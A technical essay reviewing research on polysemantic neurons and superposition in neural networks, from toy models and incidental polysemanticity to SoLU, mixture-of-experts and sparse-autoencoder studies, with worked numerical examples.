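H is the entropy of the neuron's firing, which measures how much information its yes-or-no signal can carry to the rest of the network. H is highest when the neuron fires half the time, so a lone neuron reaches its lowest loss by firing often. We need more neurons to get units that fire rarely and still have several meanings.

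Suppose a layer has 100 neurons, at most one of which fires at a time, and there are 1,000 mutually exclusive features, each present on 0.1% of inputs. If each neuron responds to one feature, no neuron fires for the other 900, and the loss is 0.9 × ln 900, or about 6.12. If each neuron responds to ten features, ten possibilities always remain, and the loss is ln 10, or about 2.30. Each neuron in the second case fires on 1% of inputs and has ten meanings, like the unit at the beginning.

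Bricken and colleagues conclude that models trained on cross-entropy will generally represent many features ambiguously rather than a few cleanly. They also doubt that any change of architecture can make a language model fully monosemantic. The example supports their conclusion about cross-entropy when there are fewer neurons than features. If the layer in the example had 1,000 neurons, each feature could have its own, and the loss would be zero. Whether a change of architecture could work therefore also depends on how many features language has, which nobody knows.

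### Is "A or B" a single feature?

If any function of the input can count as a feature, the neuron has only one meaning, "A or B", and detects it perfectly. But every unit is then monosemantic, so the term no longer distinguishes some units from others.

A better test is whether the difference between A and B matters for the network's task. It does in the example, because different tokens follow A and B, and confusing the two adds ln 2 to the loss on every input where the neuron fires. If the same token followed both, treating them as one feature would not increase the loss.

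This test is too strict. A unit for "dog" responds the same way to 200 breeds, and the breed sometimes affects which word comes next, but few people would call the unit polysemantic. The usual definition avoids this problem by requiring the features to be unrelated. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) distinguishes polysemantic neurons in this sense from the broader class of "multifaceted" neurons, which respond to several different types of feature. For example, a neuron that responds to both the sign outside a grocery store and the shelves inside is multifaceted, but its features are related.

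The loss also depends on which features share a neuron. Suppose the same token follows A and B, while C and D are each followed by a different token. If a neuron fires for A and B, the only remaining uncertainty is between C and D, and the loss falls to half of ln 2, or about 0.35. If it fires for A and C instead, two tokens remain possible in every case, and the loss is still 0.69. Cross-entropy is therefore lower when a neuron mixes features that predict similar tokens. This explains why a neuron has several meanings better than it explains why those meanings are as unrelated as Korean text and HTTP requests.

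### The same example with squared error

The result depends on how the loss measures mistakes. Suppose the model outputs four numbers instead of probabilities. The target is 1 for the feature that is present and 0 for the others, and the loss is the sum of the squared errors.

If the neuron fires only for A, the error is zero on a quarter of the inputs. On the rest, the best output is a third each for B, C and D, which gives an error of (2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)² = 2/3. The average error is 3/4 × 2/3 = 0.5. If the neuron fires for A and B, two outputs are always off by a half, so the error is also (1/2)² + (1/2)² = 0.5, and the mixed neuron no longer has an advantage.

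The mixed neuron can even have a higher loss. If errors in the output for A count four times as much as errors in the other outputs, the loss stays at 0.5 for the neuron that fires only for A but rises to 0.875 for the mixed one. Bricken and colleagues note both possibilities. They train their SAEs with squared error, so the argument about cross-entropy does not apply to the latents.

In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger compressed 512 features into 64 numbers with a random matrix and trained a network with 1,024 ReLU neurons to recover them, using squared error. Each feature was present in one input in 64, so an input contained eight features on average. To score a neuron, they presented the features one at a time and divided its strongest response by the sum of all its responses. They called the neuron monosemantic if the result was above 0.999.

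Networks trained with different learning rates reached the same loss with very different neurons, so squared error alone evidently didn't determine which kind of solution they learned. At low learning rates, many neurons were polysemantic, and most of these fired for most of the features. At the highest learning rate, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the remaining four had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999. On a second task, which required the absolute values of the features, the more monosemantic networks had lower loss.

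In the first task, the monosemantic neurons had negative biases (the constants added before the ReLU), and the polysemantic neurons had positive ones. A negative bias keeps a neuron off when its input is weak. When the researchers started training with all the biases near −1, every network ended up highly monosemantic, with a slightly lower loss. Penalising activity directly worked about as well. In this experiment, making neurons harder to activate did reduce the number of meanings per neuron.

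These networks differ from the one-hot models in more than their loss. They have twice as many neurons as features, and several neurons can fire at once, so we can't tell from the experiments how much of the difference in results is due to squared error. Even the most monosemantic networks kept about 64 neurons that responded to many features.

### Features that share a unit by accident

A network with enough units for every feature doesn't necessarily give each feature its own unit. In *Incidental polysemanticity*, Lecomte and colleagues show how two features can end up on one unit simply because of the random initial weights.

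The network has n input features and m hidden units, with m at least as large as n. In each input x, one feature is 1 and the rest are 0. The hidden layer has activity h = Wx, and the output is ReLU(Wᵀh), which should equal x. The loss includes an L1 penalty proportional to the total absolute activity of the hidden units.

At first, every feature has small random weights to all the units. Two forces then act on the weights of feature i. One makes each weight w grow at the rate (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)w, until the feature's direction has length 1. The other is the penalty, which shrinks every weight at the same rate λ, whatever its size. A weight therefore grows only if its absolute value is above

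λ / (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)

For example, if λ is 0.02 and 1 − ‖Wᵢ‖² is 0.1, the threshold is 0.2. A weight of 0.3 grows at a rate of 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.01, and a weight of 0.1 shrinks at the same rate. As the direction approaches length 1, the threshold rises and more weights shrink to zero, until only one unit represents the feature, usually the one whose weight was largest at the start.

Two features collide if they have the same winning unit, which has a chance of 1/m for any pair. If both features have positive weights, the unit's activity makes both appear in the output, and the resulting error drives at least one of the weights to zero. If one weight is 1 and the other is −1, the unit has the value 1 for "dog" and −1 for "aeroplane". The ReLU at the output removes the negative value that each feature would cause in the other's place, so the network makes no error and training does not separate them.

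With n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, and opposite signs in half of the collisions, the expected number of polysemantic units is about

n²/(4m)

Lecomte and colleagues trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 units. The number of polysemantic units fell in proportion to 1/m, as the formula predicts, and the factor of one quarter was also fairly accurate. The predicted numbers for three sizes are:

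| Units | Collisions | Polysemantic units | Share of all units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 128 | 64 | 25% |
| 1,024 | 32 | 16 | 1.6% |
| 4,096 | 8 | 4 | 0.1% |

Each input activates one unit in these trained networks, so activity is about as sparse as it can be. If the 256 features are equally common, a unit that represents two of them fires on only 0.8% of inputs. Adding units helps, but it takes many units to bring the expected number of polysemantic ones down to one, about n²/4 for n features, or 16,384 here. Lecomte and colleagues suggest duplicating a polysemantic unit, halving the outgoing weights of both copies and adding a little noise before further training, in the hope that each copy will keep one of the features.

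The result depends partly on the hidden units being able to take negative values, because a unit's sign shows which of its two features is present. A ReLU on each hidden unit would make this kind of sharing impossible. Lecomte and colleagues suggest that in other networks, context could distinguish two features that share a unit, if the features never occur in the same kind of text.

Second, no input contains two features. If an input contained both "dog" and "aeroplane", their contributions would cancel and the network would detect neither. A reader of the report predicted that polysemantic units would become much rarer, and perhaps disappear, if features often occurred together. Lecomte and colleagues agreed that this should be tested, but replied that most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together. If two features are each present on 1% of inputs independently, both are present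 on only 0.01%, so training puts little pressure on the network to separate them.

Polysemantic units therefore don't prove that a layer has run out of room, as Shi and colleagues also point out.

### Random mixtures with a high threshold

A unit can also mix many features and rarely fire because its threshold is high. Suppose a unit adds up seven features chosen at random, each present on 10% of inputs independently, and fires only if enough of them are present:

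| Features needed | Inputs on which the unit fires | Chance that a given one of the seven is present when it fires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 19% |
| 2 | 15% | 31% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 44% |
| 4 | 0.27% | 58% |

Raising the threshold from one to four makes the unit fire almost 200 times less often, but the same seven features still drive it with the same weights. The unit is just as mixed as before, because that depends on how many inputs it has. With a threshold of three, no feature can activate the unit alone, but any of 35 different trios can.

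Kenyon cells in the fruit fly's brain are a well-known example, since each combines signals from a handful of smell channels but responds to few odours. Neuroscientists usually call such mixing "mixed selectivity", which *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* describes as their term for polysemanticity.

One could again describe the unit as having a single meaning, "at least three of these seven features". This is accurate, but if the features are unrelated, it only summarizes the unit's weights and threshold.

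### An activation function that suppresses weak units

None of this rules out that sparser activity makes units cleaner on average. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tested an activation function designed to have this effect:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

The softmax turns the layer's inputs into positive weights that add up to 1, with most of the weight on the largest inputs, so strong units suppress weak ones. Multiplying each input by its weight turns (4, 1, 4, 1) into about (2, 0, 2, 0). An input of (4, 0, 0, 0) hardly changes, but (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter of its size. A feature therefore loses most of its strength if it is spread over many units but keeps it if it is on a single unit.

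The researchers compared language models with SoLU to ordinary ones at five sizes, from 1 to 64 layers. They took 60 random neurons from each model and looked at about 20 passages that activated each neuron strongly. After a minute or two on each neuron, they judged whether a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations, without knowing which model it came from.

With SoLU, the share of neurons that passed rose from about 35% to about 60% in the four smaller model sizes. In the 64-layer models, which have about 50 billion parameters, it rose from 33% to 42%. That is a difference of about five neurons in samples of 60, which could easily be due to chance, but the gain in the smaller models is too large and consistent to be explained that way.

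SoLU alone made the models perform like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. The researchers recovered this loss by adding a LayerNorm after it, which rescales the activity to a standard size. But if SoLU has shrunk a feature spread over many units and nothing stronger is present, the LayerNorm enlarges it again. The researchers suspect that mixed features survive SoLU this way. One of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right". Weak activations were much more often unrelated to these words after the LayerNorm than before it, though the sorting was informal and he knew which examples came from before the LayerNorm and which from after.

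Like the labels from Network Dissection, the ratings cover only strong activations. The researchers later became more pessimistic about the ratings, because a method that rewards a few large values could improve them without giving neurons fewer meanings.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from sparsity. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the other two. Besides making activity sparser, SoLU makes units compete and amplifies large inputs.

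### Models that switch on few experts

Mixture-of-experts models provide a larger test because they leave most of their neurons unused on every token. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) compared them with ordinary, dense models, covering 12 models and 58 concepts, including parts of speech and elements of computer code.

For each concept, they chose the k neurons whose average activity differed most between tokens with and without it, then trained a linear classifier on those neurons alone. They scored the classifier with F1, which is 1 when it finds every token with the concept and makes no false detections. If one neuron is enough for a high score, that neuron's activity tracks the concept closely.

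The experts did better than the dense models, and their advantage was largest at k = 1, where they often scored nearly perfectly. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, beat a dense model from the same family that uses seven times as many. Sparser models also scored higher. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6% of its experts on each token, outscored Mixtral, which uses 25%.

Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparse routing pushes neurons towards single meanings, but their method favours the experts. For each concept they report the best layer, and in a mixture-of-experts model also the best expert, so these models have many more chances to produce a high-scoring neuron. They also test each expert only on the tokens routed to it, which can make the task trivial. If 95% of those tokens contain the concept, a classifier that always predicts that the concept is present has an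 F1 score of 0.97 without using any neuron.

A high score at k = 1 shows that one neuron detects a concept well, but that neuron may also respond to something missing from the test examples, as with the neurons in Arora and colleagues' grammar circuits. The trend across models is suggestive, but a proper test would have to check what else the best neurons respond to.

*Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) shrinks every expert to one neuron. A small gating network chooses eight neurons from a large pool, and the largest models use less than 0.1% of their feed-forward parameters on each token. With the same amount of compute, the models predict text at least about as well as other designs.

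Schug looked for meaning in the groups of neurons chosen together in a four-layer model trained on children's stories. Tokens with similar roles often activated similar groups. The group for "dog" resembled those for other animals, and the groups for names resembled those for pronouns, but the nearest matches for "wore" had no obvious connection to it. These results don't show that single neurons are monosemantic, because a neuron could belong to the groups for animals, colours and verbs, and each token's whole group could still identify it.

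### Sparser SAEs

SAEs allow the most direct test of the effect of sparsity, because researchers can choose how many latents are active. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider et al., 2025) measured how well single latents separate known classes of text, such as positive and negative film reviews. It compared the distributions of each latent's activity in the classes. The score is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

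The average score usually rose as the SAEs became sparser, but sometimes it fell. For one set of film reviews, it dropped by 18% when the average number of active latents went from 116 to 55. For another, it dropped by 11.5% when that number went from 48 to 15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found signs of mixed latents in the same model, Gemma-2-2B, below about 200 active latents. The drops fit that finding, but the more common rises do not.

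Part of the rise may come from how the score is calculated. A latent scores 1 whenever it is active in only one class, so one that fires on a single review counts as perfectly separated. Sparser SAEs are likely to have more latents that fire this rarely, so their average score can rise even if no latent becomes cleaner.

In the published version, Fereidouni and colleagues (2026) compare SAEs with the model's own units on five datasets. On encyclopedia entries in 14 classes, the average score was 0.405 for the units, 0.621 for an SAE with about 16,000 latents and 0.680 for one with about 65,000. The order was the same on the other four datasets. But the units are coordinates of the model's hidden state between layers, where there is little reason to expect features to lie along the axes, so outscoring them is a weaker result than outscoring MLP neurons would be.

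There is also reason to expect very sparse SAEs to distort some features. Suppose "golden retriever" occurs only with "dog", and the two features' directions are at right angles and have length 1. An SAE with one latent for each feature uses both latents on a text about golden retrievers. If the second latent instead points halfway between the two directions, it can rebuild the activity by itself. This lowers the penalty from 2λ to 1.41λ, as it did for the chess text in the three-unit layer, so training favours this arrangement.

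Researchers call this feature absorption. The dog latent now fires for every dog except golden retrievers, and the golden retriever latent carries two features. Someone who looked only at the texts that activate the dog latent would find that they are all about dogs, and might well call the latent monosemantic. To discover the missing breed, they would have to search for texts about dogs that don't activate it.

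*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) gives a more general account of why SAE latents mix features. Earlier work attributed this to correlation between features. The paper argues that it depends on how often two features are present together, whether or not they are correlated. Two independent features that are each present on 80% of inputs have no correlation but occur together on 64% of inputs, while two that are each present on 1% occur together on 0.01%. By this account, latents mix features because the SAE has to reconstruct the activity accurately with few active latents.

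### One word with two senses

Counting a unit's meanings also requires deciding what counts as one meaning. A unit that fires for the word "bank" fires rarely, because most texts don't contain the word. A researcher who counts word senses would call the unit polysemantic, because it responds to both lenders and riversides, while one who counts words would call it monosemantic.

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured how much this affects the usual tests. They took 407 English words with at least two distinct senses and compared the MLP activity the words produced in pairs of sentences. Some pairs used the same word in different senses, such as "bank" for a river bank and a savings bank, while others used different words with the same meaning. In all nine models, which had 110 million to 70 billion parameters, activity was more similar when the word was the same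 than when the meaning was the same.

Ait Hou and Hwa then applied standard polysemanticity scores to the same data. Among the neurons flagged as polysemantic, about 57% of the pairs of activating inputs shared a word. Every test word was chosen for having several senses, so this figure doesn't apply to text in general. When they corrected the scores for GPT-2, only 6.5% of the flagged neurons in one layer lost the label, and 10.4% on average across layers. They consider this a conservative lower bound, since they corrected for only the 50 neurons most specific to each word. Shared words inflate the count of polysemantic neurons, but on this evidence they don't account for most of it.

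SAEs have the same problem. Between 18% and 36% of the latents active on the test words responded about equally to both senses, and an SAE four times larger did no better. Ait Hou and Hwa attribute this to latents that encode the form of a word, but that explanation may not fit some of them. Their main example fires on 47.5% of all inputs and responds to 232 of the test words, including "foot", "church" and "win". A latent that responds alike to so many words can't identify any one of them, and it looks more like one of the dense latents Sun and colleagues studied.

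## Why superposed features can be sparse without lying on any axis

Superposition depends on the columns of W, while the number of meanings a unit has depends on a row. When a layer has more features than dimensions, their directions can't all be at right angles, so reading out one feature also picks up a false signal, called interference, from others. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were rare enough, the networks kept all five and arranged their directions like the corners of a pentagon. These features are sparse, but at most one of them can lie on an axis, however we turn the axes.

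### Five features in two dimensions

The network compresses the features into its activity, h = Wx, and then tries to rebuild them:

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, so the readout for a feature is the inner product of h with that feature's direction, plus a bias. Since h = Wx, the readout before the bias is WᵀWx, and the entries of WᵀW are the overlaps (inner products) between pairs of directions.

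In a regular pentagon, the directions are 72° apart. If each has length 1, they are:

| Feature | Direction | Overlap with feature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | (0.31, 0.95) | 0.309 |
| 3 | (−0.81, 0.59) | −0.809 |
| 4 | (−0.81, −0.59) | −0.809 |
| 5 | (0.31, −0.95) | 0.309 |

Suppose only feature 1 is present, with value 1, and every bias is −0.309:

| Step | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
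|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WᵀWx | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
| Add the bias | 0.691 | 0 | −1.118 | −1.118 | 0 |
| Apply the ReLU | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ReLU alone removes the negative interference. The bias removes the positive interference but also reduces the true signal from 1 to 0.691. Trained networks compensate by making the directions longer. With a length of 1.20 and a bias of −0.447, the readout for feature 1 is exactly 1 again. But the bias subtracts the same amount whatever the feature's value, so weaker values come out too low. A value of 0.5 gives a readout of 0.28, and any value below 0.309 gives zero.

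When two features are present, the result depends on which two they are. With directions of length 1 and a bias of −0.309:

| Features present, each with value 1 | Readout |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) |
| 1 and 3 | (0, 0.309, 0, 0, 0) |

Features 1 and 2 are neighbours in the pentagon. When both are active, each adds 0.309 to the other's readout, and the bias cancels this exactly. When features 1 and 3, which are not neighbours, are active together, the readout misses both and shows feature 2 instead. Their directions sum to (0.19, 0.59), which is 0.618 times the direction of feature 2. The activity is therefore the same as when feature 2 alone is present with value 0.618, so no readout could tell the two inputs apart. If features could only be 0 or 1, the value 0.618 would never occur, and a more complicated readout could identify the pair.

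Five of the ten pairs are neighbours, so half of the pairs fail in this way. How much this matters depends on how often two features occur together. Elhage and colleagues obtained regular pentagons when each feature was present in 5% of inputs. At that rate, 20% of inputs contain exactly one feature and only 2.3% contain more than one.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove a test for how many features can be present at once. It assumes that features are 0 or 1, and requires the readout to be positive for exactly the features that are present. Suitable biases exist for every set of up to k features if, for each feature,

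(sum of its k largest positive overlaps) + (sum of the sizes of its k − 1 largest negative overlaps) < (its length)²

and otherwise they don't. In the pentagon, the left side is 0.309 for k = 1 and 0.309 + 0.309 + 0.809 = 1.43 for k = 2. The pentagon therefore passes for one feature at a time and fails for two. Three directions 120° apart have overlaps of −0.5, and they pass for two.

Larger layers can have more features present together. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an example with 50 directions in 25 dimensions, where every overlap is either 1/7 or −1/7. The left side of the inequality is 5/7 for k = 3 and exactly 1 for k = 4, so any three features can be present together. Larger sets can often be read out too, and in their example the readout correctly identifies six features.

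### Turning the axes

Two features that each lie on an axis must be either perpendicular or parallel, where parallel includes pointing in opposite directions. The pentagon's directions are 72° or 144° apart, so no rotation of the axes can put more than one of its five features on an axis. The same holds for the 50 directions in 25 dimensions, because two directions with an overlap of 1/7 are neither perpendicular nor parallel.

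When feature 1 lies on the first axis, the five features have 1, 1.21, 1.83, 1.83 and 1.21 effective units, by the measure used for axis alignment, for an average of 1.41. Rotating the axes makes some features more aligned and others less, but the average stays at 1.41 at every angle.

Two perpendicular features rotated by 45° are a different case, because rotating them back aligns both with the axes. Some superposed features can also lie on the axes. For example, four features in two dimensions can have the directions (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). There are more features than dimensions, and each feature interferes with its opposite, but every feature is axis-aligned because its direction has a single non-zero entry. Each unit carries two features with opposite signs, called an antipodal pair.

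| Features | More features than dimensions? | How many can a rotation align? |
|---|---|---|
| Two at right angles, rotated by 45° | No | Both |
| Two antipodal pairs | Yes | All four |
| Pentagon | Yes | One |

Aligning these shapes with the axes gives the network no advantage. Its readout depends on W only through the overlaps between feature directions, and rotating all the directions together doesn't change those overlaps. Antipodal pairs on the axes therefore work no better than the same pairs turned by 30°.

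A layer's size also limits how many superposed features can be aligned with its axes. A layer with m units has m axes, each with a positive and a negative end, for a total of 2m ends. If there are more than 2m features, some must lie off the axes or share an end, where their values add up to one number. If a layer represents far more than two features per unit and they remain distinguishable, most of them will usually lie off the axes.

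### Why training superposes rare features

Elhage and colleagues explain superposition by dividing the loss into two terms. They begin with a network that has no ReLU on its output. Adapting an earlier result about linear networks, they write the loss as roughly

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, meaning how much errors in its value count. The first sum is large for features that the network leaves out, and zero when every direction has length 1. The second is the cost of interference.

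Suppose the five features all have importance 1. A network that stores two of them at right angles and drops the other three has a loss of 3 + 0 = 3. A network that stores all five as a pentagon, with directions of length 1, has a loss of 0 + 7.5 = 7.5. Shortening the directions reduces this to 3 at best, so a linear network gains nothing from superposition. Making the features rarer doesn't help, because a linear readout has interference even when only one feature is present, so both terms shrink by the same factor.

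The ReLU changes the second term. For inputs that contain one feature with value 1, the loss becomes

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ)²

Negative overlaps now add nothing to the loss, and with a negative bias, neither do small positive ones. On these inputs, storing two features at right angles still gives a loss of 3. Two antipodal pairs give a loss of 1, because they leave out one feature, and a pentagon with lengthened directions gives a loss of 0.

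Inputs with two or more features still cause errors, but these inputs quickly become uncommon as features get rarer. If each feature is present independently with a small probability p, a particular pair is present with probability p². Halving p therefore halves the benefit of storing a feature but divides the expected error from interference by about four, so the benefit is larger if features are rare enough.

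Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, with two features and one unit. Each feature is 0 or 1, and h = x₁ − x₂. The readout takes ReLU(h) for the first feature and ReLU(−h) for the second. It is wrong only when both are present, because they cancel and the readout misses both. This gives an average squared error of 2p². The alternative is to store one feature and always guess the average, p, for the other, which has an error of p(1 − p). Superposition is better when p is below 1/3:

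| p | Store one feature | Superpose both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0002 |

Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five features of different importance in two dimensions. When all the features were always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two antipodal pairs. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as a pentagon.

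Features can share space more easily when they are rare, but a feature much rarer than the others can go unrepresented. When researchers made one of five equally important features gradually rarer, the pentagon formed by the features' directions at first only changed shape. Once that feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution switched to two antipodal pairs that left it out.

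Which features overlap depends on which occur together. Features that often occurred together tended to get perpendicular directions, and features that never did tended to get opposite ones. In one network, 20 features shared 10 dimensions. They formed two sets of ten, and the features in a set always appeared together. The directions within each set were almost perpendicular, so someone who studied only inputs from one set would find almost no interference, even though the network had twice as many features as dimensions.

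Elhage and colleagues suspect that the neat geometry is partly a quirk of their model. Shi and colleagues describe networks that form large overlapping blocks, clusters or rings instead when trained with other objectives or on correlated data. The argument about rare features does not require any particular shape.

### A ReLU on the hidden units

The networks above have no privileged basis, so they can't show whether superposed features would align with units if the axes were special. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to the hidden layer, making h = ReLU(Wx). This is the experiment with ten features and five neurons that went from one feature per neuron to a pair of neurons per feature. In between, the best networks changed in steps:

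| Inputs on which each feature is present | Monosemantic neurons | Polysemantic neurons | Features stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | None | 5 |
| 20–50% | 3 | 2, sharing 3 features | 6 |
| 15% | 2 | 3, sharing 5 features | 7 |
| 12% | 1 | 4, sharing 6 features | 7 |
| 5–8% | None | 5, sharing 8 features | 8 |
| 4% or less | None | 5, sharing 10 features | 10 |

The first shared code stores three features in two neurons, with directions proportional to (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (1, 1). When only one feature is present, the hidden ReLU turns its direction into (1, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1), so the neurons use three of their four on–off patterns. A readout with a bias of −1 for the third feature and no bias for the others identifies each feature correctly. If the first two features occur together, their directions cancel and both features are lost.

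None of these three directions lies on an axis, even though the neurons have a privileged basis. The axes still affect the directions, which are not at arbitrary angles. In the last row of the table, each feature uses only two of the five neurons.

In this task, the network could store the features more easily without the hidden ReLU. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained another network on a task that requires the ReLU, computing the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. A feature that doesn't share neurons needs two of them, so without superposition the network has room for only 20 features.

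When features were present on at least 30% of inputs, every neuron was monosemantic. At 10%, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic, and at 3%, a small number were highly polysemantic and stored the less important features. At 0.1%, every neuron was highly polysemantic. Between 30% and 0.1%, the neurons for the most important features tended to remain monosemantic.

The researchers also worked out how some of the neurons handled more than one feature. One neuron receives feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −½, and sends its output to A with weight ½ and to B with weight 2. If A is 1, the neuron's value is 2, which correctly adds 1 to the output for A but wrongly adds 4 to the output for B. If B is −1, the neuron's value is ½, which correctly adds 1 to the output for B and wrongly adds only ¼ to the output for A. Most of the interference is therefore from A to B. A second neuron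 also responds to A, but it lowers the output for B enough to make the interference negative, and the ReLU on the output then sets it to zero.

### Counting features or recovering them

Elhage and colleagues define superposition by counting whether features outnumber dimensions. (Their formal condition, that WᵀW isn't invertible, also covers smaller sets of features if one direction is a combination of others.)

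Shi and colleagues use a definition from Prieto and colleagues (2026), which sets two conditions for a group of features:

- Each feature's direction overlaps with that of at least one other feature in the group.
- A single decoder can recover all the features in the group to a chosen accuracy.

They measure accuracy with

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the feature)

which is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for a decoder that always guesses the average. For the two features on one unit, the ReLU readout has R² = 1 − p/(1 − p). This is 0.89 when each feature is present on 10% of inputs and 0.99 when each is present on 1%. The best linear decoder never gets above 0.5. If we require an R² of at least 0.95, the features are in superposition only if they are present on less than about 4.8% of inputs, and only a non-linear decoder can recover them. A linear probe could therefore miss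 a feature that the layer stores almost perfectly.

The two definitions give different results for some layers. The 200 features sharing four units are in superposition only under the definition that counts features. French, chess and question in the first three-unit layer are in superposition only under the newer definition, because there are just three of them in three dimensions. They meet its conditions because chess overlaps with both of the others and a linear decoder can recover all three exactly before the ReLU. Shi and colleagues assume that a layer has more features than dimensions in total, but they apply the definition to any chosen group of features, which can be smaller.

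They therefore also count how many features a decoder can recover per dimension. Only a value above 1 shows that the layer has stored more features than it has dimensions. For the two rare features on one unit, the value is 2.

The overlap condition is more useful than the feature count for deciding whether features could be axis-aligned. If two directions overlap but are not parallel, no rotation can put both on axes. Counting features can't establish this, because features in antipodal pairs can outnumber the dimensions and still all lie on axes. Neither definition requires us to look at individual neurons.

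### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Researchers sometimes treat polysemantic neurons as proof of superposition, but there are at least three other ways to get them.

**Perpendicular features off the axes.** Even with a ReLU on each neuron, a network may have little reason to align perpendicular features that rarely occur together. Mixing can also be useful. A network with one layer of ReLU neurons can multiply two variables by using

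xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

and approximating each square with several straight segments. Some neurons then respond to x + y and others to x − y. There are only two variables and plenty of neurons, but every neuron responds to both. Someone could reply that x + y and x − y are the real features, which would make the neurons monosemantic. This kind of mixing is less convincing as an explanation of a neuron that responds to both Korean text and HTTP requests, because it is hard to think of a calculation that would combine them.

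Some features may not be directions. If a model stores the days of the week in a circle, a neuron may respond to several neighbouring days without each day having its own direction. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* reports that scaling all the activity in one layer of InceptionV1 changed the meaning that later layers extracted from it, which is another sign of non-linear features. If meaning depended only on directions, scaling would have made the features stronger without changing which ones were present. The result may not carry over to transformers, which rescale their activity before most layers use it.

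A network could memorise facts as arbitrary activity patterns with no features behind them. Ten neurons have 1,024 on–off patterns, enough to give each of 1,000 unrelated facts its own. Each neuron would fire for about half the facts, and those facts would have nothing in common. Mathematicians have designed very compact networks that memorise in a similar way, but many of these need weights more precise than a computer normally stores, and training is unlikely to find them. Trained networks might still do this to a lesser degree, especially if they have to memorise a lot of data without regularities.

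Neurons can also become polysemantic because two features happen to start on the same unit, or because responding to several features lowers the loss for a neuron with one-hot activity. In the first of the three cases above, some rotation gives every feature its own axis, so a method that looks for as many directions as there are dimensions could find them all. With five features arranged as a pentagon in two dimensions, the same method would miss at least three.

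### Do trained language models use superposition?

The evidence that language models use superposition is suggestive but indirect, because nobody has a complete list of their features to count.

Elhage and colleagues based their case for superposition in real networks on the resemblance between those networks and toy ones. Real networks often have monosemantic and polysemantic neurons in the same layer, as the toy networks do. In InceptionV1, the share of polysemantic neurons rises in later layers, where features such as a dog's floppy ear are rarer than the edges that early layers detect. Superposition would explain this, but the other causes of polysemantic neurons could produce similar observations.

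Shi and colleagues describe a study by Liu and colleagues (2025) of how a model's loss depends on its width, m. If a layer stores many features in roughly random directions, the squared overlap between two of them averages 1/m. If most of the loss comes from interference, the loss should also be proportional to 1/m, so doubling the width should halve it. Liu and colleagues found this in their toy networks. For a range of openly available language models, they estimated that the loss falls as 1/m to the power 0.91 ± 0.04, which is close to the predicted power of 1 but outside the stated margin.

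Liu and colleagues treated every token as a feature and examined the matrix that turns a language model's final activity into a score for each token. Language models usually have tens of thousands of tokens and only a few thousand dimensions, so by the counting definition the tokens are in superposition whatever the model learns. The fit to the loss is more informative, but Shi and colleagues caution that it doesn't identify the cause. Other explanations might predict a similar power, and measurements of the final matrix don't show what happens in earlier layers. The toy model also predicts a different power if some features are much more common than others. A stronger test would change the width or the feature frequencies and check whether interference and loss change together.

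Ivanitskiy and colleagues also mention that some weight matrices in models such as GPT-2 resemble sets of directions at equal angles, which have the smallest possible maximum overlap. We would expect this if training kept interference low. But random directions in a space with many dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, so the spacing would have to be clearly more even than chance to be evidence that training has this effect.

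Finding many readable features in a layer doesn't show that the model uses them. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can have far more latents than the layer has dimensions, but SAEs with almost random directions score nearly as well as ordinary ones on several tests. Shi and colleagues also report a result by Hänni and colleagues (2024) that, in a wide enough random network with a single layer, a suitable linear readout can detect every combination of the form "A and B" among the inputs, although nobody trained the network to compute any of them. Evidence of use has to come from changing a feature and observing the effect on later layers.

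It is easy to mistake something else for superposition even in a small network, as shown by a series of three papers that Shi and colleagues review. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 rare features. The network did better than one that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, so it appeared to compute more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then found that the network's design had added a linear mixture of the features to the target. When they removed this mixture, the advantage disappeared.

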